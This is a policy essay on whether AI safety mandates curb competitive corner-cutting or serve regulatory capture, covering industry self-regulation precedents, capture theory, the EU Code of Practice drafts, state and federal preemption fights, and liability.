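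The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Lehane writes that the framework requires OpenAI to slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. But under a clause like the 2025 one, the strength of a company's safeguards can depend on what its least careful rival does.

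Both companies were apparently willing to be careful, but not to be the only careful one, which fits the argument for a mandate well. But there is some evidence that competition doesn't always override caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead at many points for its mission. He also announced, in a post that Hot Air reproduces, that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. These are the company's own accounts, but a six-week delay is a significant disadvantage when rivals are close behind.

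### What happened in the chemical industry

American chemical companies also shared a reputation, so a disaster at one plant could hurt them all. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) explains that the industry's trade association started the Responsible Care program in 1989 in response to negative public perception. He warns that voluntary schemes like this invite free-riding, because much of the harm from a failure falls on the whole industry.

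King and Lenox tested two predictions about the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Supporters expected shared norms to improve members' environmental performance. Critics expected that, without explicit sanctions, members would benefit from the program's reputation and do little. King and Lenox found that opportunism could overcome even a powerful institution of this kind, and concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

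A defender of Responsible Care, quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), said that the program had since replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security program with third-party verification. King's later findings were more favorable. He reports in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that participants had become more likely to have management systems that were reducing toxic chemicals, and that the program had raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern. The share price result is less reassuring, because a program can calm the public without improving safety.

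Nuclear power offers a more successful example. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. Askell and colleagues suggest that it may have worked better than Responsible Care because it has an agreement with a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions. This suggests that industry standards could do much to keep AI companies from skipping safeguards if a public authority could punish companies for ignoring them. But these are only two industries, and they differ in many other ways. Nuclear plants also differ from AI models because they are few, hard to hide and impossible to download.

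### Whether the market already rewards safety

In the example, anything that costs a careless developer more than 15 would work as well as a fine, even if it doesn't come from a government. Customers might pay more for a safer model, or an insurer might charge a careless developer a higher premium. If these incentives are already large enough, a mandate only adds paperwork.

Amodei gives the best evidence that such rewards exist. He says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This makes sense, because good researchers are scarce and a company that loses several will want to know why. But this is one executive's account of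 his own company, and thezvi suspects that some candidates mention these practices to seem a good fit for Anthropic.

The leading companies also take many safety measures that the law doesn't require. thezvi thinks it would be insane for a major developer to release a model without testing it, or without having third parties test it. If so, a floor that required only those tests would change little for the leading companies, though it could still matter for followers with less of a reputation to protect.

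Amodei himself doesn't think the market is enough. In a passage thezvi quotes, he says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Recruits and customers can only reward what they can see, and an insurer that can't tell a careful developer from a careless one has to charge both the same. Askell and colleagues point out that waiting to see which models cause accidents is a bad way for customers to learn about irreversible harms.

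Disclosure laws can strengthen the rewards for safety even when the fines are small, because customers, recruits and insurers can all use published test results. This probably works best for ordinary failures, which customers notice and care about. It works less well for risks such as help with a biological attack, where the first failure might be catastrophic.

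## The case that leading developers use mandates to raise rivals' costs

A company may want a safety law because the law will cost its rivals more than it costs the company. Economists described this motive long before frontier AI existed, and critics of Anthropic and OpenAI rely on that economic research.

### Why an industry might want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He asked why American oil refiners had obtained import quotas when they might have asked the government for cash. His answer was that a cash subsidy attracts new firms, which take a share of it, while limits on entry keep the benefit for existing firms. He therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. He cited the Civil Aeronautics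 Board, which licensed American airlines and had not allowed a new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

Stigler's study of trucks looked at rules closer to a safety mandate. In the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, which protected the roads but also shielded the railways from a new competitor. Stigler compared the states and found stricter limits where rail journeys were short, which is where trucks competed most with trains. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. Together the three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The railways' interests, the farmers' interests and the state of the roads all seem to have mattered.

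Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. According to an essay in ProMarket, his most famous line is overstated. The economist Sam Peltzman offers a milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still hold back competitors. For example, large drug companies can afford the required trials far more easily than small ones. This version is enough for critics of AI mandates, who don't have to show that the mandates are useless.

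Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), suggested how such rules win public support. When he reviewed proposed federal regulations, he expected companies to oppose the costly ones, but some feared he would get rid of them. He compared this to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down the competition. Yandle added that regulators like simple, uniform rules because they are easier to enforce, and that such rules have "a false ring of fairness". A uniform AI mandate could also seem fairer than it is if the same duty costs a small developer a far larger share of its revenue than it costs a large one.

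The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies Yandle's theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere and that people in the industry may share their concerns. A company could therefore support the same law out of concern about safety or to gain an advantage, so it is more useful to ask when a costly rule would be profitable than to ask about motives.

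### When a costly rule pays

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Salop and Scheffman modelled a market with one dominant firm and many small competitors. The dominant firm could try to drive the others out by cutting its prices, but it would lose money immediately and might never earn it back. Raising their costs can pay immediately, even if they all survive, because competitors with higher costs sell less. Salop and Scheffman say a mandatory product standard could exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

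In their model, a firm gains if the price it can charge for the same output rises by more than its cost per unit does. Suppose a leader sells 100 units and a safety law adds 0.2 to the cost of each. If the price rises by 0.5, the leader gains 0.3 per unit, or 30 in total. If the price rises by only 0.1, the leader loses 10 in total.

The price rise depends on how much the law costs the followers and on how they and the customers respond. The model implies that

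price rise = *c* ÷ (1 + *d* ÷ ((1 − *m*) × *s*))

where *c* is the increase in the followers' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) and *m* is the leader's market share. The other two terms are elasticities: *d* is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and *s* is the percentage by which followers expand their output.

If the leader has half the market, with *d* = 1 and *s* = 2, the price rises by half of the followers' extra unit cost. A law that adds 1 to the followers' unit costs raises the price by 0.5, and the leader gains 30. A law that adds only 0.2, the same as the leader pays, raises the price by 0.1, and the leader loses 10. With these numbers, the leader profits only if the law costs the followers more than twice as much per unit as it costs the leader. The leader also gains less if customers can easily switch to something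 the law doesn't cover, such as a foreign open-weight model, because the leader then can't raise its price much.

The theory fits some compliance costs better than others. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional literature has focused on variable costs, which grow with sales. An audit is mostly a fixed cost, since it costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a million. A follower that stays in business has little reason to charge more per query because it paid for an audit. So a fixed cost helps the leader mainly by driving followers out or deterring new ones, and the critics' case depends on how often that happens.

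The public may not lose even if a mandate profits a leading developer. Salop and Scheffman allow that a measure that raises rivals' costs can leave customers better off, despite a higher price, if it also makes the product more valuable to them, as a safety rule might. Their model leaves out accidents that harm people who aren't customers.

### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Anthropic had recently backed California's SB 53. Its co-founder Jack Clark called the attack perplexing, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory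 capture"*. He said Anthropic would have preferred a federal standard, and that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone.

The libertarian magazine Reason made a similar charge when Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and called for a federal transparency standard. *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued that Anthropic would face less competition if he succeeded. But the article doesn't explain how a single transparency standard would keep anyone off the market. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, whom it quotes against Amodei, supports national transparency regulation and objects to 50 state versions.

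Sacks was more specific on a March 2026 podcast quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2026). He said Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" in which developers would need Washington's approval to release new models. He allowed that the company's motives might be ideological, but said the result would still be regulatory capture because it "creates moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome". This version of the charge is easier to test because it concerns the rules' effect on competitors rather than Amodei's motives.

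Sacks attacked again on 13 September, the day after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, which told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down without asking anyone. He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He said that slowing down would earn them goodwill, and that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". By that test, Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model counts in its favour, if the company's account is accurate.

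The columnist Erick Erickson also quoted this post in Townhall, but he changed its meaning. Sacks had said that the companies would reveal their motives by failing to slow down, but in Erickson's version they would do so by insisting on their own regulatory framework. Erickson also says that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of the column and concluded that the campaign looked like regulatory capture. Claude's agreement isn't evidence, but the column makes a serious point that audits cost a start-up far more, relative to its size, than they cost a large company.

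Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, replied to Amodei on the same day as Sacks. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he called the proposal "a cartel by any other name". He agrees that AI needs guardrails but says the dispute is over who writes them. Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, report that he wants solutions to come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also wants regulation and agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he notes that Anthropic is winning the race, and he doesn't want its chief executive to set the pace.

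The accusers also have a stake in the rules. Cohere sells AI to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries, and could gain from stricter rules for its larger competitors but lose from rules those competitors write. In July it signed a letter from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, supporting open-weight models. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the biggest AI companies except Anthropic signed it. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and start-up investors generally benefit when start-ups face fewer rules. The accusers may still be right, but their claims need as much checking as Anthropic's.

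### Compliance costs and approval queues

Suppose again that compliance costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and less than 0.01% for Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was reportedly about $65 billion in August. The cost per dollar of sales is more than a hundred times higher for the smaller company.

Amodei answers that the rules he supports spare smaller companies. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports him saying that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors". Many of these proposals exempt developers whose revenue or training costs are below a threshold, or apply only to the most advanced models. California's $500 million revenue threshold does spare smaller companies, but the EU's duties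 for the most capable models bind small developers too.

Stigler's theory allows for exemptions like these. He noted that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so they tend to get favourable treatment. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, while the largest could import only 3.8%. Large firms may therefore have helped shape a law even if it exempts small ones. A leading developer might accept an exemption for companies too small to threaten it, as long as the rule still burdened the mid-sized ones that could.

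But compliance may be a small part of what keeps start-ups out. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the cost and scarcity of advanced chips already stop most of them before they have to think about regulation. A company that can pay for a training run large enough to fall under SB 53 can probably pay for the paperwork. Fixed compliance costs would matter more if a law required expensive security or months of outside testing.

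Waiting for approval could be a bigger obstacle. Sacks calls the idea a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He predicts long waits for testing that would handicap the United States against China. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though each must follow food safety and labour rules.

An AI licence that depended only on a published safety test would be much harder to use against newcomers than one that let the agency decide who should compete. A health inspector checks whether the kitchen is clean, and any number of restaurants can pass. The Civil Aeronautics Board asked whether the public needed another airline, so existing airlines could argue that it didn't.

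Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act requires approval before release, so this objection concerns proposals. Amodei has suggested letting the government block dangerous models, and Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced ones, according to the newsletter amuse on X. If only the most advanced models needed approval, the leaders would be the first to wait, and a three-month queue could erase nearly all of their lead over the best open-weight model. A follower that caught up would also have to wait, perhaps with less money to survive the delay. amuse on X warns that a small developer whose work is stopped by the government may lose its investors and engineers before it wins an appeal.

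### Scarce or partial auditors

A law that requires an outside audit also gives power to the auditors. If only a few are qualified, developers may wait months for an audit, and auditors may serve their largest customers first. Gomez compares this to credit ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three rating agencies and never published criteria for others to qualify. There were still only three 25 years later. The agencies collected their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated, and later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

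The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, tries to deal with this problem. According to amuse on X, the bill would require large developers to have an independent audit every year to check that they follow their published safety frameworks. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue that have also spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the previous three years would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework itself is good enough. The Commerce Department would license these organisations, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would check every year whether there were enough of them, whether new ones could enter the market, and whether they were independent.

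The newsletter contrasts a company with $5 billion in revenue, which can keep a scarce assessor on retainer, with a 12-engineer laboratory that can't. But by the newsletter's own account, the laboratory wouldn't need a licensed assessor. The shortage is more likely to hurt middle-tier developers, if the largest companies have already booked the best auditors. The annual review would reveal a shortage but wouldn't train new auditors, and amuse on X calls the review useful but late. The newsletter suggests requiring assessors to publish waiting times, give written reasons for a rejection, and accept valid evidence from a previous assessor so that developers could switch more easily.

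An auditor can also be too close to one of the companies. Dario Amodei names METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, as an example of an evaluator that Anthropic would let into its offices. Sacks says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative reports that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, partly funds METR. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, and his wife is the company's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister.

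METR, however, says it takes no money from AI companies. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei's plan would also let the evaluators publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely made it look bad. Neither Sacks nor Erickson points to a METR finding that was softer on Anthropic than the evidence justified.

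These ties would matter more if a law made METR the judge of Anthropic's competitors. Even honest evaluators who had spent months inside Anthropic might come to regard its methods as the normal way to be safe, and mark down a rival that worked differently. Letting developers choose their evaluator would reduce that risk, but they could then pick a lenient one. Payment can also bias an evaluator. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If so, Accenture has the same reason to please its client that the rating agencies had.

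### Antitrust exemptions

Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress. According to Infobae, he acknowledges that this would be legally difficult and need a US antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Gomez points to an exemption that European carmakers won in 1985, after arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers needed control over who sold and serviced them.

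The breadth of an exemption matters a lot. The Mercatus Center, another free-market institute, says any collaboration should be judged mainly by whether it is likely to hurt consumers, for example by restricting output, excluding rivals or suppressing innovation. Two developers who warn each other about a new kind of attack restrict nothing, but if they agree to train less capable models, they slow innovation on purpose and need a strong safety reason to justify it.

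The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act is now before the Senate. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced it in July, two months before Amodei's essay. As Mills describes it, the bill would create a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about threats, and its sponsors say the law against price-fixing would stay intact. That doesn't sound like permission to agree on a pace of development. The bill could still raise followers' costs, because one of the threats it targets is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If the leaders worked together to stop others from distilling their models, followers would lose a cheap way to catch up.

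An agreement to limit the pace of AI development could be profitable in itself. The companies would spend less on training, and each model would sell for longer before a better one replaced it. But an agreement that bound only Anthropic and OpenAI would give their competitors time to catch up, so the two would want the limits to cover those competitors too. Sacks takes this as a sign of a cartel, and complains that they want evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". Amodei makes the same demand on safety grounds, arguing that voluntary limits don't bind companies that refuse to cooperate.

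The details of a pacing rule would help distinguish these explanations. A limit on only the most capable models would let followers close the gap, so a company that mainly wanted to keep rivals out would have little reason to ask for it. A limit on models far behind the frontier would look more like protection from competition. But followers now reach the leaders' earlier scores within months, so a model that trails the frontier today may soon be as capable as those that led Amodei to call for a slowdown.

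## The case that industry influence makes the mandates too weak

Companies can also gain from a safety law that requires very little of them. They can tell the public that they are regulated, and the law may prevent a stricter one. On this view, the industry has lobbied to weaken the rules until they require less than the leading developers already do, so a careless developer behind them can carry on as before. This would be weakening capture, whereas Sacks and Gomez complain about strict rules.

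A modest floor can still stop the leaders from backsliding and make less careful followers catch up, but a floor below what every developer already does changes nothing. SB 53 is hard to place in either group because each developer writes its own promises. In September 2025, a researcher who follows the companies' policy work wrote that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act looked too weak to make much difference. But he deferred to experts he trusts, who were more optimistic, and concluded that both laws would be substantially good for reasons he didn't really understand. At the time, New York had not yet adopted the amendments that brought its law close to California's.

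### What 17 interviews found

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked AI policy experts how companies influence American rules for general-purpose AI. Under their definition, a law counts as regulatory capture only if it is bad and companies sought it.

They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with academics and other researchers, six with American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, three with European think tanks and one with a British think tank. They didn't contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

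| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials in private meetings, at dinners and at briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Company money and computing power affect what researchers study |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold important facts and publicise favourable ones |
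| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives for their expertise or prestige |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored content, host events with news outlets and befriend journalists |

Only four experts thought donations and gifts were important at the time. One mentioned companies flooding officials with information, and one mentioned companies obstructing the bodies that write technical standards.

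Companies can set the agenda simply by telling officials that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. They can also offer their own practices as the model for a law. Wei and colleagues cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 as examples. One think-tank executive feared that such announcements would set the agenda for regulation. SB 53 later required large developers to publish a safety framework, which several already had. That fits the executive's prediction, but legislators may have copied the frameworks because they were the only approach anyone had tried.

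Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Their examples included exempting particular companies, letting the industry regulate itself, and moving duties from model developers to the businesses that use the models. Some also worried that authorities would fail to enforce the rules, as they often had with earlier technology companies.

Only three experts discussed companies using policy against their competitors, and two of them doubted it. One said developers had not yet made a commercial success of their products, so they weren't trying to protect a market. That reason is much weaker now, given what Anthropic earns. The other, an economist, argued that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter when a training run costs billions, which is still a good argument.

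The former congressional staffer described a motive between weakening a rule and using it against rivals. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, because it would then spend little more to comply while its competitors would have to raise their practices to the same standard. Such a law would require little change from the leading companies and much more from the others, which is also what many supporters of a safety floor want.

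These interviews can't show how much influence companies have. The counts record how many experts thought a channel was important, not how often companies used it or whether it changed a law. Wei and colleagues didn't choose the experts at random, and they interviewed them before SB 53 or the EU's Code existed. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they might disagree about whether a given law fails the public. Most of them didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn readers not to conclude from their work that companies had captured it.

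### How the EU's Code changed between drafts

Lobbying over the EU's Code of Practice is easier to examine, because the successive drafts and some of the companies' papers are public. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and about 1,000 interested parties contributed.

Those parties didn't have equal access. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports that the companies that develop models had their own workshops with the experts in charge. About 350 other organisations, including rights groups, academics and small firms, had to submit questions before meetings and could respond during them only with emojis. They got their own workshop only after the third draft. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl both campaign against corporate lobbying, but they quote from the companies' papers and interviewed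 participants.

Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" become an optional risk instead of one that every developer must assess. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, criticised the code's second draft more broadly. It argued that copyright duties should require only "reasonable efforts", and it objected to compulsory third-party risk assessments.

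The third draft, published on 11 March (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025), weakened the provisions on discrimination and copyright. It made it optional to consider discrimination as a risk, and it replaced a duty to investigate the copyright status of other people's datasets with one to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

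The final text took back some of the concessions on copyright. Freshfields' *The final general-purpose AI code of practice* finds that it "significantly raises the bar for compliance" compared with the third draft. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes both stricter and looser terms. The duty to obey copyright holders' machine-readable opt-outs now applies when a developer scrapes data from a site but no longer when it only crawls the site. The measures for informing copyright holders must now be "appropriate" and not just "reasonable".

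| Request or complaint about the second draft | The final Code |
|---|---|
| Discrimination should be an optional risk | It isn't among the four compulsory risks |
| Copyright duties should require only "reasonable efforts" | Stricter than the third draft |
| Third-party risk assessments shouldn't be compulsory | External evaluation is compulsory, with two exceptions |
| Developers should have to publish less | They publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |
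| Reports every six months take up essential staff | The most capable models generally still need six-monthly updates |

The companies won some of these points and lost others. Even where they won, the drafters may have had their own reasons. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, the drafters said they demoted fundamental rights because a developer can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so the businesses that build on it should be responsible.

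The best evidence that industry influence weakened the Code is about discrimination and copyright, not the tests and safeguards that a developer might skip in a race. A non-profit employee who followed the talks told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had also resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but far less than they resisted the copyright rules. The Code leaves a larger gap for free-riding by letting each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, but the investigation doesn't trace that provision to any company's request.

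The companies' strongest bargaining tool was the choice of whether to sign the Code. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that some EU officials measured the Code's success by whether large companies signed it, which let those companies demand changes in return. Meta announced in February 2025 that it wouldn't sign, months before the text was final. The US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, as Kroet (2025) reported in April in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. But the Commission could have imposed its own common rules if the Code had come too late or proved inadequate, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*.

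### How preemption could make rules uniform and weak

In the United States, the main dispute about weakening the mandates is over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Floor preemption lets states set stricter rules than the federal law but not weaker ones, while ceiling preemption also bars stricter rules.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a developer gains 15 by skipping safeguards. One large state imposes an expected penalty of 20 for skipping them on any developer that sells there, and the other states impose none. A developer that wants customers in that state has a reason to keep its safeguards. Congress then passes a law with an expected penalty of 5. If the law is a floor, the state's penalty of 20 still applies. If it is a ceiling, the expected penalty is 5 everywhere, and any developer comes out 10 ahead by skipping safeguards. A ceiling with a penalty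 of 20 would be just as uniform and would deter developers from skipping them.

The first attempts at preemption offered almost nothing in place of the state laws. In mid-2025, a budget bill contained a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November, Republican leaders considered putting a similar ban into the annual defence bill, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025), but that attempt also failed.

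President Trump then tried to discourage state laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. He also directed the Commerce Department to list such laws (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026). The order didn't repeal any state laws, and Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no power to eliminate them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

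Two months later, on 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill, HB 286, and considered it "unfixable". The bill, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, had much in common with SB 53. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. It had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This shows that a state bill can fail under federal pressure even when no federal law forbids it. The letter isn't direct evidence of capture, because it came from the White House, not a company.

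In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws imposing "undue burdens". It also opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered more of a bargain in June. Their draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and undergo an independent audit every six months. Both the freeze on state regulation and the audits would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

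Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft didn't distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them. In the same article, Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complains that the draft turned the states' floor "into a federal ceiling". *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade associations supported the draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, objected to the preemption. A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states also opposed the preemption.

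The draft would have been stricter than SB 53 on audits, so this ceiling wouldn't have been especially low at first. The greater danger was that states couldn't respond to new risks that appeared during the freeze. Fiefia told a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with a narrower clause. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at statutes like SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315,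 although the word "new" might suggest that existing state laws would survive.

This bill would also be stricter than SB 53 in some ways, with annual audits, minimum requirements for safety frameworks and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. But it would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds that decide which developers it covers, and the summary mentions no power to lower them. An official who disliked regulation could exempt more developers without another vote in Congress, and the states apparently couldn't fill the gap in those three areas.

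On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make Section 9(b) a floor, so that it overrides only state laws that protect the public less than the federal law does. She has not released the full text, and Obernolte had not signed on to her changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which may help her, but none of the three speakers on the December panel expected a comprehensive AI law within a year.

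Under a floor, somebody would also have to decide which law is more protective. That is easy if a state doubles a fine, but harder if it requires incident reports sooner than the federal law does and doesn't require audits.

### Whether a low floor is still worth having

Legislators can strengthen a weak mandate later, and there are signs that they do. SB 53 passed in 2025 without compulsory audits, but Illinois added them in its own law, and both federal proposals include them. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's new version would also require audits and disclosures for AI systems that help build their successors.

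But legislators can also weaken safety requirements. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, after Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued. The new law relies mainly on notices, and EPIC says it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". A federal ceiling would prevent states from strengthening requirements in the areas it covered, so the fact that laws can improve favors floor preemption over a ceiling.

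Disclosure can also matter more than the small fines suggest, because courts and regulators can use what developers publish. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the EU's Code sets a standard of reasonable care even for companies that don't sign it. If a company ignored the Code and its model hurt someone, an American court could treat that as negligence and award damages far above any fine in SB 53. They add that a clear standard makes the risks easier to insure. This is a prediction, since they don't cite a case of a court using the Code this way. The Code would also work best as a legal standard where it is specific, but it often leaves the details to the developer.

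The record must also be available to the people who need it. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would make developers publish their annual audit reports, with redactions. But the licensed assessors' reports on the largest developers would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The bill would also protect the assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except those brought by an injured person for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. That protection might attract more assessors, but it would remove one reason for them to be careful.

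The industry's main argument for preemption is that a single standard saves money, especially for small firms. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, told the December panel that inconsistent state rules could lead some services to withdraw from certain states. By CCIA's count, states considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and provides little information about what small firms spend on compliance.

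The cost argument is also weaker for frontier safety laws than for state AI laws in general. Schruers's example was online safety, where some states require age checks but restrict the personal information needed to carry them out. That could burden a small company, but the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not apply to small developers, and large ones can afford to keep track of a few state laws.

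A single standard also doesn't have to be weak. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections nationally. If Congress did that, few states would have much reason to add rules of their own, so companies would get most of the consistency they want even if states could still exceed the federal standard.

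## The case for liability instead of rules set in advance

Legislators who write a safety mandate must decide which safeguards to require and how heavily to punish a breach, and companies can lobby them on both decisions. Some critics would rather let developers choose their own safeguards and have courts make them pay for any harm.

### How liability removes the saving

In the earlier example, a developer that skipped safeguards came out 15 ahead, but that figure left out harm to the public. Suppose a developer that skips safeguards causes an expected 30 in public harm, one that uses them causes none, and victims can recover the full amount in court. Skipping safeguards then leaves a developer 15 worse off, whatever its rival does.

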